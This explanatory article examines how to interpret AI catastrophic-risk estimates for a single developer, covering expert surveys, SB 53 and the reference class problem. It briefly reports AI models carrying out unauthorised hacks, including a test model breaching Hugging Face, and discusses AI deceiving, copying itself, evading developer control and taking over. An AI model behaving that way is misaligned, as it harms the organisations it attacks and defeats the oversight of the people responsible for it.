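# Interpreting catastrophic-risk frequency estimates for a single AI developer

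## What do catastrophic-risk figures for AI count?

Catastrophic-risk figures for artificial intelligence are estimates of how likely AI is to cause very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths, the collapse of infrastructure or losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. Researchers, forecasters and employees of AI companies publish them, usually as a percentage chance of some outcome by some date. Other people then repeat the percentage, often when discussing one frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time). Most of the figures describe the risk to the world from AI systems in general, whoever built them, and very few are about a particular company.

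### Units and periods

The meaning of a 10% chance of catastrophe depends on whose AI the figure covers. A figure for the world is the chance that AI of any origin causes at least one catastrophe, including systems from companies, armies or criminals who modified a free download. A figure for the industry covers only what commercial developers build. A 10% risk from a single developer would be much worse, because other developers could add to the total. For example, if ten developers each carried a 10% risk and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

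A figure for a developer also differs from a figure for one model, because a company may release several models in the period. Each model has many deployments (one customer's use of it in one product, for example), and a deployment can involve millions of separate interactions. Reading 10% as the risk per interaction would be absurd. If people had a billion interactions with AI over the period, again as an illustration, and each carried the same small independent risk, a total risk of 10% would mean a risk of roughly one in ten billion per interaction.

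The period matters as much as the unit. If the yearly risk *q* is constant, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵀ. A 10% risk is therefore equivalent to about 2.1% a year over five years, 1.05% a year over ten years, and 0.14% a year over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100. Mistaking a ten-year risk of 10% for a yearly risk would raise the estimated risk over the decade to about 65%. These conversions assume a constant yearly risk, which is doubtful for a technology that changes this fast.

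### Counts, models and judgements

Engineers and insurers usually want a group frequency, which is the share of cases in a defined group that end in a given outcome. The cases might be developers, deployments or developer-years (one developer operating for one year). The direct way to get a frequency is to start by counting outcomes. In cybercrime, the FBI recorded 859,532 complaints and $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats the loss figure as a minimum because it covers only reported losses. Calculating a frequency would also require the number of people or firms at risk, which these figures don't include.

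A risk model produces a different sort of number. Anterola and colleagues multiply three quantities for each route by which an attacker might do harm:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They calculate this once without AI and once with it, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. For example, 1,000 attempts a year with a 2% success rate and $5 million lost per success give an expected loss of $100 million a year. If AI raised the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected loss would be $225 million, an increase of $125 million. An expected loss does not show how likely a catastrophe is. The extra $125 million could mean 25 more thefts of ordinary size each year, or a one-in-800 chance each year of a single $100 billion disaster.

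Models of this kind can describe one company's product, because the analyst can vary how the company releases it, but their inputs are weak. Anterola and colleagues describe their parameter values for cyberattacks as illustrative priors, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support a threshold. Their baseline for global cybercrime damage is also uncertain. They estimate about $500 billion a year, which is thirty times the FBI's tally, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

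The remaining option is to ask people what they think, and nearly every published figure for AI catastrophe is an elicited judgement. Nobody has recorded an AI catastrophe on the scale that the surveys define, so a count of past cases gives zero. Smaller incidents have occurred. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and within weeks Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their own AI tools had carried out hacks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. An analyst could use such incidents to estimate a rate of unauthorised intrusions per developer-year, but converting that into a rate of catastrophes would require a further judgement about how often an intrusion grows into a catastrophe.

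### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a large set of such judgements from a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously, read the others' pooled answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. This study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The study covered 24 risks, including discrimination, loss of privacy, weapons, unemployment and AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human goals. Experts rated the severity only of risks within their expertise, so between 34 and 163 people contributed to each figure.

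For each risk, the experts distributed 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the five years from 2025 to 2030. The points on the top level are the probability of catastrophe. On the scale published by MIT FutureTech, the research group whose website presents the results, harm was catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial loss or property damage, or one of several outcomes with no numerical threshold, such as global democratic collapse or a total surveillance state. Where a risk could do several kinds of harm, the experts were told to rate the worst one.

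This broad definition pushes the figures up. An expert could choose the top level for financial losses alone, with no deaths. The question also didn't require a single event, so a long series of frauds might qualify. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after pilot testing because some of the risks already did more damage than that each year and would have counted as catastrophes before the survey began.

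The experts estimated probabilities under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new AI-specific safeguards, the mean probability of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities (AI systems able to deceive, design weapons or copy themselves, among other things), 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for the centralisation of power, 16.6% for competitive dynamics and 12.8% for false information. Under "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm at 12% each, and inequality and unemployment and the centralisation of power at 11% each. Competitive dynamics dropped to 7%. No risk fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the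 description of the mitigations brief, and they accept that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated real-world frequencies. The 95% interval around the figure for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows roughly how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how wrong such experts might be as a group. Saeri and colleagues give two reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high. Some of the experts volunteered, and people worried about AI may be more likely to volunteer. The experts also rated the risks they work on, which may be the ones that concern them most.

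The 24 figures cannot be added up to give an overall probability, because the same catastrophe can fall under several headings. The eighteen risks at 10% or more would alone sum to at least 180%. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". MIT Sloan explains in an article on the study that competitive dynamics is a condition that can intensify other risks, not a separate harmful use of AI.

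The chance of *at least one* catastrophe implied by the experts' answers depends on how much the risks overlap. If eighteen risks of exactly 10% were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the risks overlapped as completely as the figures allow, it could be as low as the largest single figure, which is at least 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated but did not ask for this joint probability, so their data do not determine where the chance falls between those two values. Different sets of experts also rated different risks, so the 24 figures are not one group's consistent view.

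None of the figures is an estimate for a single company. The question was about a risk and did not specify a developer, so an expert's answer could include harm from any AI system, in any country, used by anyone. Some of the risks could not be attributed to one company even in principle, because competitive dynamics require at least two competitors and unemployment depends on what employers across the economy do. The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk, but that rating covers who should address a risk, who is able to, and who contributes to it. It does not give developers' share of the probability, and dividing a global figure among them would require assumptions that the study does not supply.

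### Forecasts and personal estimates

A much stricter definition of catastrophe produces much smaller numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is more than 800 million people at today's population. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its standing panel of AI experts how likely an AI-related catastrophe would be in two scenarios. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, the median estimates were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, they were 1%, 5% and 10%.

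A 10% figure appears here too, but it covers the period to 2100 and applies only if progress is rapid. The rapid-progress medians imply a risk of about 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.1% a year after that, so a constant yearly rate is a poor guide.

The 21.5% in the Delphi study and the 1% or less by 2030 in the institute's study may not contradict each other. The institute's threshold for deaths is some 800 times higher, and an event can't qualify through financial loss. The institute also reports medians, while Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very worried respondents can pull upwards. How much of the gap would remain if both panels answered the same question is unknown. The institute's own estimates are much higher when the threshold is lower. For an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert gave 62%,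 and the median superforecaster (a person with a proven record in forecasting) gave 70%.

Some researchers at AI companies have also given estimates. In September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, Evan Hubinger wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans". Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to keep AI systems acting as humans intend. CBS News quoted his estimate as ">10% within the next decade". That figure covers human extinction from AI worldwide, and he did not write that Anthropic would be the cause. The Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* stressed that this was his personal view, not an official probability from the company. According to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, he called the risk from existing models "low" and was warning about future systems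 that might improve themselves, so his figure is not an estimate for any model Anthropic's customers can use today.

The Los Angeles Times altered the estimate almost at once. The summary above its article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the period as "this decade" instead of the article's "within the next decade", and it credits the number to researchers in the plural. Coxon did speak of the end of the decade, but the article quotes no percentage from him. A 10% risk over the years left before 2030 or 2031 would mean two to three times the yearly risk of 10% over ten years.

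Personal estimates also differ greatly between forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people discussed their disagreements about AI. The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Past accuracy does not settle which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared specialists and superforecasters on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found they did about equally well. Those questions were short-range, and skill at them may not carry over to forecasts about the end of the century.

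### A definition tied to one developer

California's legislature took a single developer as its unit. Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts only risks that are "foreseeable and material" and that come from what a frontier developer does with a frontier model, whether it is building, storing, using or deploying it. That activity must "materially contribute" to harm above one of two thresholds: "more than 50 people" killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses of "more than one billion dollars". Either way the harm must arise from a single incident, in which the model does one of three things:

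- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes harm from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, harm from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

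The act's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times lower than the Delphi study's, but its definition is narrower in other respects. It excludes unemployment, false information and the centralisation of power unless they result from one of the listed actions. It also excludes losses that build up over five years, because no single incident causes them, and dangers that nobody could have foreseen.

The Forecasting Research Institute's question about 50 deaths comes closest to the statute's threshold, but the match is poor. Its forecasters considered, among other things, transport accidents and errors in infrastructure and military systems. Many of these would not involve a frontier model, which the act defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The 62% estimate also covers the whole world, so a developer cannot use it as the figure in its own risk assessment.

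The act specifies which outcomes a developer is to consider and how close its own part in them must be to count, but it sets no probability or time period. Two developers may both contribute materially to the same incident, so adding up all developers' risks under this definition may not give the risk for the industry. A number for one named company would be a single-case probability. Philosophers have long debated whether such a number exists apart from the group chosen for comparison, a question known as the "reference class" problem.

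| Figure | Unit | Period | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.5% (dangerous capabilities, business as usual) | World, one of 24 overlapping risks | 2025–2030 | Over 1 million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | Saeri and colleagues |
| 12% (the same risk, pragmatic mitigations) | World, one of 24 overlapping risks | 2025–2030 | As above | Saeri and colleagues |
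| 0.08% (slow progress); 1% (rapid progress) | World | By 2030 | Over 10% of people die within five years | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 2% (slow progress); 10% (rapid progress) | World | By 2100 | Over 10% of people die within five years | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 62% (median expert) | World | By 2050 | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Forecasting Research Institute |
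| 20% (worried group); 0.12% (sceptical group) | World | By 2100 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Over 10% (Hubinger's personal view) | World | Ten years from September 2026 | AI kills all humans | CBS News |
| No percentage | One frontier developer's activity | None set | Material contribution to over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | AGORA |

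## Does one developer have a risk of its own?

A company belongs to many groups at once, and the groups can have different failure rates. To turn a group frequency into a probability for one company, an analyst has to choose one of these groups as the reference class. The reference class problem is that different choices give different probabilities, and the data often do not show which choice is right.

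The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in 1866, when he wrote that "every individual thing or event has an indefinite number of properties" and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes (quoted in Stern, 2010, *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*). *Reviving Frequentism* (Hubert, 2020) names Venn, Hans Reichenbach and Richard von Mises as forefathers of frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies of observed events. On this view, a single case has a probability only as a member of some class. Von Mises accepted this and, according to Stern, thought it "total nonsense" to name any particular value as an individual's risk.

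People who treat probabilities as degrees of belief have a similar problem. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, cite the philosopher Alan Hájek's 2007 paper *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* for the point that such people must still choose a starting probability before seeing any data, and that this choice raises much the same difficulty.

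### One developer in three classes

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the chance that Alder, an imagined frontier developer, will have a serious security incident next year in which one of its models breaks into another organisation's computers. Alder tests its models only on isolated networks. The numbers below are invented.

| Class | Developer-years | Years with an incident | Frequency | 95% interval |
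|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI companies | 2,000 | 20 | 1% | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| Frontier developers | 40 | 8 | 20% | 9% to 36% |
| Frontier developers that test only on isolated networks | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |

Alder belongs to all three classes, so the analyst could put its risk at 1%, 20% or 10%. Each frequency correctly describes a different group, and they conflict only when the analyst applies them to Alder.

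The narrowest class is a natural choice because it reflects the most information about Alder, but it also has the fewest cases. Its interval runs from 0.3% to 45%, even generously assuming that the ten developer-years are independent. If the analyst kept adding details, the class would eventually contain only Alder.

The rule also fails when classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose Alder lets its models work unsupervised for days at a time, and frontier developers that do this had incidents in 4 of 12 developer-years, or 33%. Some of them test on isolated networks and some do not. The analyst has one class at 10% and another at 33%, and neither is narrower. If Alder is the only developer in both, there is no data from other developers that combine the two practices.

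*Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes a court that faced this choice. Customs officers at Kennedy Airport caught Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen and New Jersey toll collector, with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. The court had to estimate how much he had carried on what may have been eight trips. A government statistician used data on Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport over the same period. He could instead have used data on smugglers caught anywhere, or on toll collectors, and each class would have given a different estimate.

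### From group to individual

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) examines two ways of relating group frequencies to individual probabilities. The more familiar one goes from group to individual, using the frequency of an outcome in a class as the probability for each member. Whether this is legitimate depends partly on what probability means. Under a frequentist interpretation, the cases must be repeated trials that are alike in every relevant respect. Companies do not come close to meeting this condition, as tosses of one coin do.

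Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief needs only a weaker assumption, that the cases are interchangeable to them. This means that swapping the cases' labels would not change the joint probabilities they assign to the outcomes. Dawid's example is a large group of students sitting an exam. An examiner may be sure that the students differ in ability without knowing which ones are more able. The group's failure rate is then the right probability of failure for any student, including one called Karl. If the examiner learns that Karl is unusually bright, the group's failure rate stays the same but is no longer the right probability for him.

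Karl's risk of failing statistics may have more than one legitimate figure, even when the examiner knows nothing special about him. If he sits many exams, the figure could be his own failure rate in his other subjects or the other students' failure rate in statistics. Each is reasonable for someone who has only that information, and the two will usually differ. An analyst has the same choice between a developer's own record and its peers' record. Dawid notes that a method for combining all the exam results exists in principle, but it needs advanced mathematics and is hard to apply.

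Dawid considers whether a risk estimate would settle down as the analyst adds more detail, using the example of Sam, whose risk of dying within a year an insurer wants to know. The insurer can match Sam with people of the same age and sex, then with those who also smoke, drink and exercise as he does. Dawid finds little reason to expect the frequency to approach a stable value, which might then be called Sam's true risk. It would also be hard to check whether it did, because the matching group shrinks until only Sam remains. For a coin toss, enough detail about the thumb, the air and the table might make the result fully predictable, and the probability would then be 0 or 1.

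A long-run frequency may also depend on how early events happen to turn out. Dawid describes an urn with one red ball and one green ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. Over many draws, the share of red draws settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the early draws strongly influence that value. Nothing in the urn at the start determines the final share. A developer could resemble the urn if an early accident made it more careful, or if a lucky run made it complacent. Its long-run accident frequency would then depend partly on chance and would poorly describe its risk in the first year.

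### From individual to group

The other route starts with a probability for each individual and tests the whole set against what happens. The test is calibration. If a forecaster gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ for *n* events, and each outcome *e* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the forecasts are calibrated overall when

(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n* ≈ (*e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ) / *n*

This compares the forecasts with the outcomes, so it does not assume that any event has a true probability.

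Overall calibration is easy to achieve. In a place where it rains every other day, someone who always forecasts a 50% chance of rain is calibrated overall. A stricter test requires rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast value, but the constant 50% forecast passes that too. It fails if the examiner checks only the odd-numbered days and it rained on all of them. In Dawid's strictest version, the examiner can use any information the forecaster had to select days, such as Tuesdays that followed two wet days, and the forecasts must be calibrated on every such selection.

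If two forecasters use the same information and both pass this strict test, their forecasts must converge as the series goes on. In the long run, therefore, the information and the outcomes together allow only one set of probabilities. Dawid cautions that this gives little in practice. A forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts and still pass, so the result never determines the probability for a particular day or person. There is also no general method that is sure to produce forecasts that pass.

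The result also applies only to forecasters with the same information. In the invented data on Alder's class, frontier developers had incidents in 8 of 40 developer-years. Those that tested on isolated networks had incidents in 1 of 10, so the rest had them in 7 of the other 30, or about 23%. An insurer who doesn't know how developers test can give every frontier developer a 20% risk and be calibrated. An insurer who does know can use 10% and 23%, which average 20% across the 40 developer-years, and also be calibrated. Both are right given what they know, but the better-informed insurer's figures are more useful.

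Dawid concludes that individual risk is relative to an information base, meaning the set of facts that the forecaster takes into account. He writes of objective individual risks that "there are no such things!" So Alder has a risk of its own only in the sense that an analyst can give a defensible probability for it based on stated information, but there is no hidden number that all good analysts would find whatever they knew. Some estimates are still better than others, because an analyst who has relevant information should use it, and a long run of forecasts can show that a forecaster is unreliable. Dawid also accepts a reason to deliberately use only a few characteristics, which is that more cases then match and the forecasts are easier to test.

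Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, takes a similar view. He argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, which involves choosing what to record about a situation and a rule that turns the record into a number. He defines calibration for finite sets, where the sum of the probabilities should equal the number of events that occur. Nobody can check a single forecast of 10% this way, because the sum is 0.1 but the number of events can only be 0 or 1.

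Ten forecasts are not much better. With ten independent 10% risks, the chance of a year without an incident is 35%, so such a year would barely count against the forecasts. Höltgen gives a general bound on how often a sample will mislead. If a method's forecasts are wrong by 20 percentage points on average across a whole population, fewer than 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 cases would make the error look smaller than 5 points. For samples of ten, the upper bound is 90%.

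### When valid models disagree

Medicine has far more data than AI safety, and its models still give the same person very different risks. Stern, a physician, describes a 1995 study in which Lemeshow and colleagues applied two models of the risk of death to 11,320 intensive-care patients. The models were about equally well calibrated and equally good at separating patients who died from those who lived, and their average predictions differed by only one percentage point. Yet the two predictions differed by 10 to 20 points for 19.1% of the patients, and by more than 20 points for another 19.8%.

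The models' predictions could match on average but differ for individual patients because the models used different facts about each patient. One used 12 risk factors and the other 13, and they shared only three: coma, blood oxygen and creatinine (a measure of kidney function). In effect, each model placed the same patient in a different reference class.

Stern uses a population of six patients to show that this can happen without any error in the models. Three of the patients, say, will have a heart attack and three will not. There are nine ways to divide them into a high-risk group of three, two of whom will have a heart attack, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom will. All nine are equally well calibrated and separate the patients equally well, but each patient is in the high-risk group in some divisions and in the low-risk group in others.

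These disagreements can change treatment. Chang and colleagues describe a comparison of three validated scores for heart disease that doctors can use to decide who should take aspirin. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used.

Lemeshow and colleagues advised against using the intensive-care models to decide an individual's treatment but considered them suitable for comparing hospitals and planning clinical trials. Those uses depend on averages over many patients, which the models predict well. By the same reasoning, a figure for frontier developers might help estimate the total number of incidents in the industry but be a poor basis for choosing between two companies.

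### The dispute over violence-risk scores

Psychologists and statisticians have debated a related question in criminal justice, where courts and parole boards use scores to estimate how likely a person is to become violent. One program can report a likelihood between 20% and 32%, with a best estimate of 26%. In 2007, Hart, Michie and Cooke argued that such estimates may be precise for groups but have margins of error too wide to be useful for individuals.

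They illustrated this with a card game, which Dawid quotes. A player wins unless the dealer turns over a diamond, so the chance of winning is 75%. Hart, Michie and Cooke used Wilson's method, a standard formula for the margin of error around a percentage, to calculate 95% confidence intervals for different numbers of deals. The interval was 74% to 76% for 10,000 deals, 66% to 82% for 100 deals, and 12% to 99% for a single deal. They took the last interval to mean that the player cannot be highly confident of winning or losing.

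Dawid, who wrote a reply with Peter Imrey, regards the last interval as a misuse of the formula. In a single deal the player's success rate can only be 0% or 100%, so a range from 12% to 99% does not describe the possible outcomes. It also does not describe uncertainty about the 75%, which follows exactly from the make-up of the deck. Setting the number of deals to one would also give the same interval, 12% to 99%, whether the 75% was estimated from ten past deals or ten million.

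Dawid is a party to this dispute, but the arithmetic is easy to check, and he is right on this point. The claim is wrong only about the special margin of error for an individual. A probability of 75% already expresses the player's uncertainty about the next card.

Hart, Michie and Cooke could fairly reply that a parole board, unlike someone drawing from a known deck of cards, can only estimate how often people with a given score become violent, and that the prisoner may differ from those people in ways the score leaves out. Both are good reasons for caution. The uncertainty in the estimate calls for an ordinary confidence interval around the group frequency, such as the 0.3% to 45% for Alder's narrowest class. The possible difference between the prisoner and the group is the reference class problem again, and no formula for sampling error can measure it, because it depends on facts missing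 from the data.

### Can more data settle the disagreement?

Roth and colleagues prove that disagreement between valid models need not last if there is enough data, though Stern regards it as unavoidable. If two models often disagree by a wide margin, researchers can use the cases on which the models disagree to improve at least one of them.

Suppose two models predict the risk of death for 10,000 patients. For 1,200 of them, model A's prediction is more than 20 percentage points higher than model B's. Model A's predictions for these patients average 50% and model B's average 25%. The researchers check a fresh sample of such patients and find that 30% died. Model A's predictions were 20 points too high on average, so the researchers subtract 20 points from its predictions for this group. They then look for another group on which the models disagree, correct whichever model is further from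 the observed death rate, and continue until few disagreements remain.

The procedure must end because each correction lowers a model's mean squared error by at least a minimum amount, and that error cannot fall below zero. Let α be the share of cases on which the models differ by more than ε. In at least half of these cases the same model gives the higher estimate, which gives a group containing at least α/2 of the population. The models' averages for that group differ by more than ε, so at least one of them must be at least ε/2 away from the true average. Correcting that model reduces its mean squared error by the group's share of the population times the square of the correction, which is at least (α/2) × (ε/2)², or αε²/8.

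Roth and colleagues claim that people can reach agreement on a probability, but not that the probability they agree on is true. They give the example of a world in which it rains on half of all days. Each day might have a 50% chance of rain, or God might have decided before the start of time which days would be wet. Records of past rain cannot distinguish the two. But if somebody starts to predict the wet days correctly, everyone who says 50% has to admit that a better model exists.

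Chang and colleagues go further and present the procedure as a solution to the reference class problem. They argue that analysts no longer have to pick one class, because they can combine what different models get right. The amount of data needed also does not depend on how detailed the descriptions are. Roth and colleagues say the result would hold even if each person's record included the position of every molecule in their body. For insurers with millions of customers, this is a good practical answer to much of the problem.

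It does not work for a handful of developers. The number of fresh, independent cases that is enough to guarantee agreement is of the order of

log(1/δ) / (α³ε²)

where δ is the accepted chance that the procedure fails. This leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic terms. For models that agree to within 10 points on roughly 90% of cases, with a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 300,000 cases. Relaxing the target to 20 points and 80% of cases brings it down to about 9,400. Fewer might be enough in a favourable situation, since the formula gives a guarantee and not a minimum. But ten developers produce only 100 developer-years in a decade, and those are neither independent nor drawn from unchanging conditions.

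The rarity of catastrophes also makes the risk harder to estimate. Suppose one analyst puts each developer's yearly risk of catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. If developer-years were independent, the chance of no catastrophe in 100 of them would be 37% on the higher estimate and 90% on the lower one. Observing no catastrophe in that time would therefore favour the lower estimate by only about 2.5 to 1, which is too little to settle a tenfold disagreement.

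Another difficulty would remain even with more years of data. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still disagree. They cannot say what his probability is. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or giving the person the benefit of the doubt, which is feasible because there are so few of them. Among ten developers, each company is 10% of the population, so a guarantee that covers 90% of cases could leave out the one a regulator is asking about.

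### Does extinction have a reference class?

So far the problem has been that a developer belongs to too many reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that human extinction caused by AI has no usable class. They call the difference from other forecasts "a matter of degree, not kind", because choosing a class always involves judgement. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to future ones. For car accidents, they suggest the choice of data might change an estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events, such as a country leaving the euro, are harder to estimate, and extinction by AI is much harder still.

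They reject the classes that others have proposed, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. In their view, none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They contrast this with asteroids. Astronomers have never observed an impact that threatened humanity, but they have observed thousands of small ones, and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones.

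Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions can't take the place of a reference class, because ordinary scoring hardly penalises people who exaggerate very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the right probability and another who is just as good but never goes below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of telling them apart with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with another. Someone who says 1% when the right answer is one in a million could therefore have an excellent record.

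Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tries to build the classes anyway. He asks how likely it is that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AI more capable than people across a wide range of tasks) would cause human extinction by 2070, and he compares its arrival with several kinds of past event. He calls the work rough and offers the results as starting points, which people should adjust in the light of other arguments. These are his figures for a 50-year period:

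| Reference class | What he counts | Lowest | Highest | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Other species that die out | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Human extinctions | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects | Almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | Incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

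The chance of extinction comes out between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how he interprets and combines the classes. The average is about 4% with an arithmetic mean and about 0.03% with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to the highest values.

The reference class problem also appears within a single row. About half of all species of very large animals died out after humans arrived, which suggests a figure of 50%. But Freitas-Groff points out that humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as he knows the others have not caused any extinctions. With the same evidence about extinct animals, the figure falls to 6.25% if the class of intelligent newcomers is all great apes, and to 0.11% if it is all 450 or so species of primate.

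No invention has yet caused human extinction, so the figures for inventions depend heavily on an assumption. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard prior (an initial spread of belief about the rate). Under this prior, after *n* harmless inventions, the next one has a risk of 0.5/(*n* + 1). Grouping past inventions into seven broad categories gives a risk of about 6%, while listing eighty separate inventions gives about 0.6%.

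Critics call this exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering the other's class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that laying them out shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. He also answers the complaint that animals are irrelevant by arguing that many reasons for worrying about AI are about intelligence in general, such as the claim that any intelligent agent will try to acquire resources. If so, they should also apply to intelligent animals, and the history of those animals is a fair test of them.

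Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies to the final numbers. Freitas-Groff's weights for the classes are his own judgements, and the top of the resulting range is more than 1,600 times the bottom, which is too wide for a government to judge whether a burdensome restriction is worthwhile. Their objection is limited to public policy. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, but they say that governments need reasons they can explain to the people a policy burdens.

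The best counterargument, from a reader's comment under their essay, is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is small either. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asks whether policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor think those who want to restrict AI development should bear the burden of proof, but that does not follow from the lack of a reference class.

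A more basic limitation of Freitas-Groff's classes for a single developer is that their members are species, inventions and natural hazards, and the event he wants to predict is the arrival of superhuman AI, whoever builds it. Consumer products come closest, since companies make them, but a recalled car is a poor model for a catastrophe. For less extreme harms, such as intrusions like those of 2026, an analyst can count cases of the same kind as the event in question, though the cases are few and the choice of class is still open to dispute.

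## When can developers be treated as interchangeable?

An analyst who has counted incidents among frontier developers still needs a reason to apply the resulting frequency to Alder, the imagined company above. Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, treat this step from a population or sample to a new individual as central to statistical inference. In a 1979 version of the paper, they complain that standard methods concentrate on the data and tend to ignore how the new case is connected with them. They make that connection by asking whether the new case is exchangeable, or interchangeable, with the old ones, an idea that comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti.

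### The definition

Suppose each of *n* developers either fails or does not fail during some period. Let Xᵢ be 1 if developer *i* fails and 0 if it does not. The developers are interchangeable for an analyst if, for every pattern of outcomes x₁ to xₙ and every reordering π of the labels,

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = P(X_π(1) = x₁, …, X_π(n) = xₙ)

An analyst who treats developers as interchangeable has a view about how many will fail, but not about which ones. Ten developers have 1,024 possible patterns of failure. Because all patterns with the same number of failures must be equally likely, the analyst has to choose only eleven probabilities, one for each total from zero to ten.

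Developers with equal individual risks are not interchangeable if swapping their labels changes the joint probabilities. Suppose an analyst gives companies A, B and C a 10% chance of failure each, but believes that A and B rely on the same security software and would only fail together, while C is independent of both. The chance that A and B both fail is then 10%, but the chance that A and C both fail is 1%, so B and C cannot be swapped.

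Joint probabilities determine what the analyst learns from each outcome. The chance that the next developer fails, given the record so far, is the probability of the record with that failure added, divided by the probability of the record alone. José Bernardo, a statistician at the University of Valencia, says that assessing joint probabilities is necessary and sufficient for predicting a new observation from similar ones.

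The judgement also applies to only one kind of outcome at a time because, as Lindley and Novick point out, cases can be exchangeable in one quantity and not in another. Ten developers might be interchangeable when estimating leaks of customer data, but not when estimating how often models help users make biological weapons, if only some of the developers train their models on specialised biology.

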